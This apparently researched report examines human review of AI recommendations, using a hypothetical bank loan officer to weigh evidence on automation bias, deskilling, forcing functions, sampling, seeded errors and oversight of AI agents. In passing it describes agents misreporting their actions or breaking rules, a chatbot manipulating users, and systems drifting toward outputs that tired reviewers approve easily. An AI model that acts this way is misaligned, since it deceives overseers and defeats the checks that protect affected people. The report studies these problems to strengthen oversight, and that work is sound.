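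Finally, disagreeing can be risky for the reviewer. If she overrides the system and it later proves right, the mistake is visibly hers. The EDPS warns that fear of this can stop people from using powers they formally have, as the Polish employment offices illustrate. Sánchez describes a legal version of the problem for doctors, who may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for ignoring a right one. In practice, disagreeing is harder to defend, because only a doctor who followed the recommendation can say that the system misled her. Rules add to this imbalance when they require a written justification only from people who depart from the recommendation, as Italy's draft employment decree appeared to do.

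These mechanisms call for different remedies. A warning about automation bias might help someone who has stopped paying attention, but it doesn't protect someone who has noticed the error and fears her manager. It also doesn't help with the first mechanism unless it gives the reviewer a way to tell good advice from bad.

### From the laboratory to the office

Researchers need mistakes to study, so their experiments include far more of them than most workplaces would tolerate. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. It is hard to say whether people catch a smaller or larger share of mistakes in daily practice. The share might be even smaller if frequent errors make participants in experiments suspicious, or larger if participants relax because no patient will suffer.

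*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study from real care in which computers misread heart traces as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. This harm is serious, but clinicians apparently rejected about three-quarters of the wrong readings, far more than the radiologists did with their simulated AI. Doctors learn to read heart traces themselves and may know which errors a particular computer tends to make, which participants can't learn in an afternoon's experiment.

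Laboratory studies also tend to remove the reviewer's main advantage, which is access to information that the machine lacks. For a fair comparison, researchers usually show the person and the machine the same information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI to the details that the professionals would see. In a real bank or personnel office, the reviewer can telephone the applicant, read a letter that the system ignored, or recognise that a gap in employment was parental leave. The professionals in the study said that they added value by assessing such individual circumstances, but they could not do this in the experiment. Its results are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who have extra information and use it, and stronger evidence about the many reviewers who see only what is on the dashboard.

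People who check an AI's recommendations one at a time in daily practice may not see how often it is wrong overall, a problem that experiments on individual cases can miss. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had used it every day, but Sánchez observes that they saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not judge its performance across a population. Reviewing each alert more carefully would not have revealed the size of the problem.

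Most of these experiments are also too short to show how relying on AI for months or years affects people's own skills.

### Will better models make review pointless?

In the 2024 meta-analysis, where the AI was stronger, the human-AI pair fell further short of the AI but also improved more on the human alone. These figures don't imply that improved models "may actually lead to poorer outcomes", as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop". If the hotel-review system's accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, and that of people using it rose from 69% to 82%, the gap between them would double even though people would be right more often.

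The better argument against review is that reviewers still make mistakes of their own when the model makes few. In the knee study, clinicians corrected about two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses and went wrong in fewer than 1% of the cases where it was right. Because the AI erred on 9% of readings, they corrected far more errors than they introduced. If they behaved the same way with an AI that erred on 1%, they would introduce about as many errors as they corrected, and with an even more accurate AI their review would do net harm.

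As the system improved, the reviewers would probably learn to trust it and override it less, so they would overturn fewer right answers but also catch a smaller share of the wrong ones. The remaining errors might also be harder to see. Either way, the benefit of review would shrink, and the bank would be paying for many checks that changed nothing.

This reasoning assumes that the reviewer has the same evidence as the system and is merely less accurate. Stronger models do make review by such a person less useful, and the two meta-analyses suggest that this has already happened in many decision tasks. But a reviewer who knows something the system doesn't can still catch errors that a better model would miss. However capable the bank's model becomes, it cannot account for a year of parental leave if the application form has no place to mention it. She may need to step in only rarely, but each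 correction is worth as much to the applicant as before.

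## Does using AI weaken the thinking that review depends on?

If the bank's system is rarely wrong, the loan officer gets little practice correcting it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over usually demands more skill than normal running, but the machine has been doing the routine work that would have kept that skill fresh.

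Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply directly to a loan officer, though her points about manual control don't. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. If an officer stops working out for herself whether applicants can repay once the bank installs its system, she may still know the lending rules but be slow to notice when they don't fit a case. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants in 1983 relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. Similarly, someone who joins the bank in 2028 may never assess an application without a score beside it.

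### Effort, skill and decisions

Critical thinking is hard to test until researchers define it as something people do. For a reviewer, it means checking the evidence, considering alternatives and judging when to rely on the system. The loan officer thinks critically if she compares the score with the employment record, can say what would justify granting the loan, and accepts the system's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

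AI could affect how much effort a reviewer makes, how well she can judge a file without the system, or how good the final decisions are. One of these can change without the others. Someone with a calculator puts less effort into a sum and is more likely to get it right, and may or may not get worse at mental arithmetic. Studies often measure only one of these effects, and the result is weak evidence about the others.

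The best-known study of effort is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of using AI and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They mostly reported less effort than without AI, in 55% of examples for evaluating quality and 79% for understanding and organising information. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while greater confidence in their own ability was associated with higher odds.

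Some participants explained why they did or didn't check. A sales representative with a daily quota had no time to think about the results. A pharmacist double-checked a document for her professional development review because an error might get her suspended. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that quotas can discourage checking and that the threat of suspension can encourage it.

The survey doesn't show that AI weakens thinking, because participants rated their own effort and nobody tested their skills or decisions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused less effort in general with less critical thinking. People may also trust AI most on tasks that need little thought anyway. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposal for testing what people retain after using AI, also distinguishes reporting less effort from losing a skill.

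*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. Each wrote with an AI model, a search engine or no tools for three sessions. The AI users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and struggled to quote their own essays accurately. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the former AI users wrote unaided and still showed signs of low engagement.

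That is too little evidence for the study's claim of a "cognitive debt". In a published critique, *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design needed about 159 participants. They also found that the study's results and discussion sections contradicted each other about which group quoted more accurately in the last session. Weaker connectivity could reflect a shift in attention or lower motivation. People naturally find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write, and remembering a sentence is a poor test of critical thinking.

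### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

Evidence from real work comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

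This is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients in the before and after periods differed. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, suspects that other differences still distort the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that neither adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The first half of that objection is weak, because adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, much like the headline rate, and the drop only narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced growths did stay the same.

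The study also has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it can't separate lost skill from reduced effort. Zhou describes an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marks might keep looking less when it is off, even if they can recognise an adenoma as well as before.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a somewhat different measure from the Polish one:

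| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Unaided detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group between the first and last phases. But the trial was not randomised, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a decline in unaided detection.

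Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline might be temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the AI, since it did not improve their results. The Polish case is more relevant to the loan officer because her bank does not plan to remove its system, so what matters is how well she judges while using it every day. Even if her judgment would recover once the system was removed, a decline in the meantime could harm applicants for years.

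AI may even help some people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later work than those who had trained conventionally. However, they studied only six doctors and relied on existing records.

### What randomised experiments add

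Randomised experiments control better for differences between groups, although most are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. They gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

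That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this test by asking the AI. A second experiment with 585 people used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, but this difference could have been due to chance.

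People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. More likely, the people working alone got more practice during the session, while some of those with AI lost interest once it was removed. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist. The experiment is therefore better evidence about practice and motivation than about the decline of an established skill.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. The 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost as many as people who never had AI. Participants chose their own approach, so the hint-seekers may have been more motivated, although the groups had performed similarly at the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance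 depended more on how much reasoning people kept doing themselves than on how often they asked for help.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something closer to professional work by randomly assigning 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group did not finish significantly faster either.

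Again, the averages hid large differences. Developers who asked for explanations or worked to understand the generated code scored 65% to 86% on average, depending on their approach, while those who relied on the AI to write or repair the code scored 24% to 39%. These groups were small and self-selected. Still, the trial supports Bainbridge's concern about newcomers, because it measured whether people acquire a skill in the first place.

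Longer studies exist mainly in education. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After adopting AI, they got higher marks on homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned, and homework is largely for practice, unlike a bank's loan files. *Epistemic Transfer* also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues, who found an immediate benefit from AI and no later loss of skill.

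There is fairly good evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning, at least when they use it to get answers. It is much less certain whether AI erodes skills that experienced professionals already have.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up skills to machines before, often without regret. Few bank employees can still add long columns of figures in their heads, and applicants are no worse off. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the thin field evidence of deskilling with meta-analyses of earlier technologies that suggest the opposite. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, described one possible reaction to the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

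Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If the AI is on for every patient, that gain of 8 percentage points may matter far more than a decline in unaided skill. In Poland, however, doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. A gain of 8 points on half the examinations and a loss of 6 points on the other half would leave patients only about 1 point better off on average. The figures come from different populations, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the net benefit depends heavily on how often people must work without the tool.

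It also matters whether failures are obvious. A broken calculator usually shows a blank screen, and its owner can borrow another, but a loan system that counts parental leave as unemployment produces a score that looks like any other. The law relies on the loan officer to recognise the error. Her bank cannot tell a regulator that she is meaningfully involved in its refusals while maintaining that it doesn't matter whether she can still assess a loan.

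Greater reliability doesn't remove this difficulty. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene. A bank might reasonably object that this makes a good system more expensive to supervise than a mediocre one. That objection supports changing the officer's legal role, but until the law changes, she needs the skills that role requires.

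She doesn't need every skill that the system has replaced. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because AI can easily correct syntax errors, but they tested code reading and debugging. The bank could likewise let its officers forget how to calculate a debt ratio by hand, as long as they can tell when the ratio is based on the wrong income.

### What an employer could have to do

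A duty on the officer to think critically would achieve little if her employer let the necessary skills decay. The employer's duties could include providing training, regular practice without AI and tests of competence, all of which leave records that an inspector can examine.

Training is the easiest option to organise, but the evidence that AI literacy training changes behaviour is weak. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a survey of Chinese university students in which those who depended more on AI reported weaker critical thinking. The link was weaker among students with better information literacy, but this is a correlation between questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show that a course would have helped. In the medical trial with planted errors, physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course could still be misled by the errors.

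A better test would randomly assign loan officers to take a course or not, then count how many errors each group caught several months later. Asking the officers whether the course helped would not be enough. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also cites experiments in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help.

The content of a course probably matters more than its length. Lee and colleagues recommend teaching people to check AI output against other sources and judge whether it fits the task, while maintaining their basic skills in gathering information and solving problems. Bainbridge doubted that people would understand or remember much theory without practical exercises. An afternoon spent reviewing real loan files, including some the system got wrong, would therefore be more useful than a lecture on automation bias. Feedback during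 ordinary work may help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that prompting people to reflect on their thinking reduced how much of it they handed to AI.

For practice, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Some operators were already taking manual control themselves, and at one automated plant managers had to be present at night to prevent it. A bank could give its loan officers a few files a week without a score. Old files would be even better, because the bank knows whether those borrowers repaid and can tell officers when they were wrong. It can do this only for loans that it granted.

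The doctors in the Polish study were already doing almost half their examinations without AI, and their detection rate apparently fell anyway. If the decline was real, practising without AI for an occasional day may not be enough to maintain people's skills unless someone also tells them what they missed.

Competence tests would provide that information. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford monitors each doctor's detection rate and examination time, and helps those with low rates improve. A bank could test its officers every year on files with known errors, without showing them the system's score. The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require such tests, but its requirement of "necessary competence" would make little sense if it applied only on the day the bank appointed the reviewer. The bank should run the first test before it installs the system, so that if an officer does badly years later, it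 can tell whether she has lost the skill or never had it.

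## What makes a reviewer's check more effective?

A loan officer can be very good at assessing loans and still miss the system's mistakes because she is exhausted or afraid of her manager. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS later adopted in simplified form. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that:

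- Causal power: she can change the outcome. An override button doesn't count if the bank ignores what she does with it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the case, the system and her own options to recognise a risk and avert it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
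- Fitting intentions: she wants to use the other three to reduce the risk.

The EDPS's version redefines self-control as the agency to override the system, which leaves out the point about attention. In the original, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result, and she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. So a bank can't fairly blame an officer for missing an error if it gave her no real power to correct it or no time to find it.

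According to Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly groups the requirements of Article 14 of the EU AI Act under the reviewer's authority, comprehension and environment. She has no separate category for the reviewer's intentions, perhaps because a provider can't build them into an interface.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge a reviewer needs, since that depends on the setting. An employer can therefore use their list to find out what its reviewers lack, but it would need experiments to prove that the oversight works. Researchers have run such experiments on only some of the possible measures.

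### Thinking before accepting

The best-known measures, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants, who identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In one design, participants had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

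When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately, with an explanation, found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, but people with no AI managed 49%. Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so people must also have rejected some good advice. The averages imply that their accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right.

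A forcing function may therefore suit a bank that considers one kind of mistake worse than the other. For example, a bank that would rather grant a few bad loans than refuse good applicants could make officers think first only when the system recommends a refusal.

Forcing also reduces acceptance of the system. The better participants did when the advice was wrong, the less they tended to like and trust the system. On the full task of finding and replacing the ingredient, only people who enjoy mental effort got significantly better at resisting bad advice.

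The three designs did not differ significantly in their results, but they take different amounts of time. Making an officer decide first on every file would use up most of the time the bank hoped to save by buying the system, while a button that reveals the score adds almost none.

Prompts that ask people to reflect have a weaker record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, and others had to consider what would happen if one step changed. People accepted flawed work less often with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, but neither differed significantly from no prompt. In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the assumptions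 prompt appears to reduce accuracy, but this may be a coding error, since the analysis also reverses which tasks people found hard.

Neither prompt noticeably increased mental load. Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, although it was the worse of the two, so an employer that asked its staff which one to use would probably have picked it.

Asking for written reasons may not help either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings that appeared when a chatbot tried to manipulate people's choices. A warning reduced the share of manipulated recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%, and requiring a written response as well brought no detectable further benefit. The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, the paper suggests trying light support such as warnings before anything more demanding. By contrast, *First Impressions*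 (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection, combined with the AI's explanations, reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Making people think seems to help in some settings, but a bank would have to test it on its own officers and files.

### Scores and explanations

Confidence scores serve epistemic access by showing the reviewer which recommendations to doubt, but the evidence for them is mixed. *First Impressions* cites another experiment, on estimating house prices, in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust in a model. But in the meal experiment, a message about the AI's confidence did no better than an explanation alone. The success of the clinicians who read knee scans doesn't establish whether confidence scores helped, because the clinicians also had other aids.

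A more basic limitation of confidence scores is that they can be high even when the system is wrong. If the bank's system counts parental leave as a year without work, that error wouldn't lower the confidence score, and a high score would discourage the officer from opening the file.

The way a system's reliability is worded also matters. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that, in a medical task, stating the risk of error protected people against bad advice better than stating the system's accuracy. Replacing "95% accurate" with "wrong about 1 applicant in 20" gives reviewers the same information and requires no other change to the system.

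Explanations meant to help reviewers find mistakes can instead increase over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people more likely to err when the AI was wrong, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. The EDPS describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

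Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. An explanation is more useful when it gives them something specific to check. If the loan officer has the applicant's employment record, she can compare it with "No employment from March 2023 to February 2024" and find the mistake in seconds, whereas "Low employment continuity" sounds reasonable and gives her nothing to compare.

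### 400 recommendations a day

Suppose the bank's system makes 400 recommendations a day, and one officer reviews them all in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. The clinicians in the knee study spent less than ten seconds on a scan with AI, but 72 seconds is hardly enough to read a loan file and compare it with an employment record, let alone telephone the applicant. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 400 files take almost 67 hours, and the bank needs more than eight reviewers.

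In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make.

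A bank could likewise send only some of its files to a person. The table assumes that the system recommends 100 refusals a day:

| Files reviewed | Time per file | Full-time reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 72 seconds | 1 | Little time to look beyond the score |
| All 400 | 10 minutes | 8.3 | Cost |
| The 40 least certain | 10 minutes | 0.8 | Misses confident mistakes |
| All 100 refusals | 10 minutes | 2.1 | Misses loans wrongly granted |

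The easiest way to give reviewers more time for each case is to send them only the uncertain ones. Sterz and colleagues describe one technique for this, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the system goes ahead with it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which restricting people's choices in this way improved accuracy on certain tasks.

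If the system makes 20 mistakes a day, half of them among the 40 files it is least certain about, even a perfect officer who checks those 40 would catch only ten. She would have 80 minutes left, enough to check eight of the other 360 files at random, but she would have only about a one in five chance of finding any of the remaining mistakes that day. Over 20 working days, she would check 160 of these files and could expect to find four or five mistakes. If several involved parental leave, the bank could correct the system.

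Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding a system's faults but does little to protect a particular applicant. The EDPS recommends that samples represent different groups of people and include more of the high-risk cases.

Reviewing every refusal would be better for applicants. It would need about two officers instead of eight, and a person would see the parental leave case however confident the system was. It also fits Article 22 of the GDPR better, because a bank that reviews only uncertain files leaves the system's confident refusals solely automated. But no one would check the loans the system wrongly grants, which could hurt both the bank and borrowers who can't repay.

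Sorting also changes how people work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that tagged some examinations as normal and let radiologists read these one after another in a separate list. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations there and then switched to different software for the rest. They had practical reasons, but the AI's label influenced how they would read an image before they opened it.

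### Second reviewers and seeded errors

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, provided she doesn't just defer to her colleague. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of this "four-eyes" principle. In the sequential version, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel version, each decides without knowing the other's answer, which encourages independent thinking.

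Some evidence comes from breast screening, where many programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first reader in some cases. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI than if it came from a person. Human reviewers may therefore be more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. However, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

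Someone also has to resolve disagreements between the AI and the human reader. The same article cites a trial in which replacing one of the two readers with AI increased cases sent to arbitration by 38%, and another evaluation in which the increase was 11%. Both programmes still saved work overall because people did fewer initial readings.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, points out that arbitration corrects the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. Two loan officers who both learned the job from the same system's scores may miss the same errors. If two officers each spent ten minutes on every file, the bank would need almost 17 reviewers, so a second review makes sense mainly for selected cases, such as refusals that the applicant disputes.

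Seeded errors, which are mistakes planted deliberately for reviewers to find, help keep reviewers attentive, whereas a second reviewer may be as inattentive as the first. Airport security already uses this method through Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. The EDPS says this prevents complacency and helps screeners learn, but cites no figures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends using seeded errors in AI oversight and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining.

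The bank could put four such files among the day's 400. At ten minutes each, they would take 40 minutes of staff time and give the officer feedback that her ordinary work doesn't. An inspector could use the same method to test whether officers actually review the files. But if the bank punished every miss, its staff would learn to look for the fakes.

### Protecting people who disagree

None of this helps when an officer notices a mistake but decides it is safer to say nothing. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may leave a bad recommendation alone if they have to file a report whenever they override one. Italy's draft employment decree has the same imbalance. A bank could instead ask for the same short explanation in a random sample of cases, whether or not the officer agreed with the system.

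Targets can also weaken a reviewer's check. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a government system compared people's tax records with the income they had reported and sent demands to repay welfare benefits. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because management set targets for the number they issued.

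Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets, rewarding careful review, and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. The recommendations are sensible, but they rest on workplace experience and general reasoning. No trial has shown how many more errors reviewers catch when their jobs are safe. These may also be the most expensive measures available, because the bank has to accept that each officer will close fewer files.

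Monitoring reviewers could help show whether such protection works. For example, an employer could track whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People also adapt to being measured, so a bank officer who knows that the bank records how long each file stays open can leave one open without reading it.

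### When the system acts in many small steps

So far, the officer has had one recommendation to check per applicant. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, might collect the applicant's payslips, email her about a missing document, correct her record and draft the refusal. If the officer has to approve each step, 400 applications could produce thousands of requests a day.

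Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise an AI agent while trying to do their own work develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. These users have to follow the agent's plan, its reasoning and its use of other software, which appear faster than they can read. Mitchell and colleagues add Bainbridge's point about fading skills and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

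They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train the system on it, they may reward outputs that tired people approve easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. The system could then become harder to oversee without anyone intending it.

The loop is a hypothesis, and the claim about fading skills relies partly on users' own accounts and on the essay-writing study of brain activity, which is weak evidence. Approval fatigue has better support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, call it a core vulnerability. However, it also cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. Some of these users may have stopped approving every step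 because they had learned when to intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that would reduce the number of approvals and make each one more effective. An employer can define what the agent may do without permission, leave routine checks to software, and require explicit verification before consequential steps. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Breaks and rotation address the fatigue that remains. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research for many of these ideas but don't test them together, and they concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

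*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction". That slightly exaggerates, since a bank could require such approval, though there would then be little point in using an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, illustrate the dilemma with an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. She saves no time if she approves each reply, but if she only reviews monthly patterns, she may discover too late that the agent has shared confidential work with a journalist.

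They propose doing much of the oversight before the agent starts. The person in charge sets rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent works within these terms, and afterwards she inspects its records and revises the terms. A bank might let its agent request documents and correct spelling, for example, but require it to consult an officer about any employment gap longer than three months.

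This is a more realistic job for a person than approving thousands of steps, but it can fail at every stage. She may forget to mention parental leave, the agent may misapply her rule or break it, and she may overlook the breach when she inspects the records. The records may also be wrong, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done. Baum and colleagues discuss the danger of an illusion of control, and they want rules set in advance to complement intervention while the agent is working.

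Reviewing a plan in advance also does not ensure that anyone thinks about it. Participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues reviewed such plans and still accepted flawed ones. For lending, the best compromise is probably to govern the preparatory steps with rules set in advance and save the officer's time for the refusal itself, which is still a single decision that she can check against the file.

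### The people around the reviewer

Nearly all these measures concern one person and one system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relations between people. She draws on research in fields as different as radiology and policing, suggesting that professionals develop expertise by interacting with others. If that is right, a bank can't create good oversight just by choosing a skilled officer and providing a better interface.

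Banks discusses three relationships in particular. Professionals who use AI learn from one another, and she worries that a confident score or fluent answer will make them less likely to ask a colleague. Professionals also need to work with developers, who may not understand how the job is done in practice. And their decisions affect people who know things about their own lives that aren't in any file.

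Her essay is theoretical and doesn't measure whether better relationships lead to fewer errors. But it helps explain how reviewers get knowledge that a system lacks, often from other people. Faas and colleagues report that participants in the grading workshops also wanted to exchange views with other reviewers.

In the loan case, the applicant can explain that she was on parental leave, but only if the officer's manager allows time for a phone call. A colleague may remember two similar files from last week. The officer can then correct all three decisions, but the system will make the same mistake again unless the officer can also reach the developers.

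## How could an inspector tell real review from a signature?

An inspector visiting the bank could confirm within an hour that it has appointed a reviewer, trained her and given her an override button, but none of this would show whether she reads the files. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) traces the problem to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that a person be able to recognise and override a bad output. A regulator can see only procedure, such as an assignment or a training record, which Bauer calls "a poor proxy" for this ability. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the point is hard to dispute.

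An inspector can learn little from the reviewer's decisions either, because careful and careless reviewers would both approve the system's correct recommendations. Their decisions would differ only in the cases the system gets wrong, and nobody has identified which cases those are.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring human oversight does not prove it, and lists what to verify instead, including how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, and the time they spend. An inspector could ask the bank for all of these, but the bank or its staff can manipulate each one.

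### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest measure to use. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggested it in its consultation paper as a starting point for further investigation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, proposes comparing the rate with the machine's measured error rate. It says that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine "is not reviewing".

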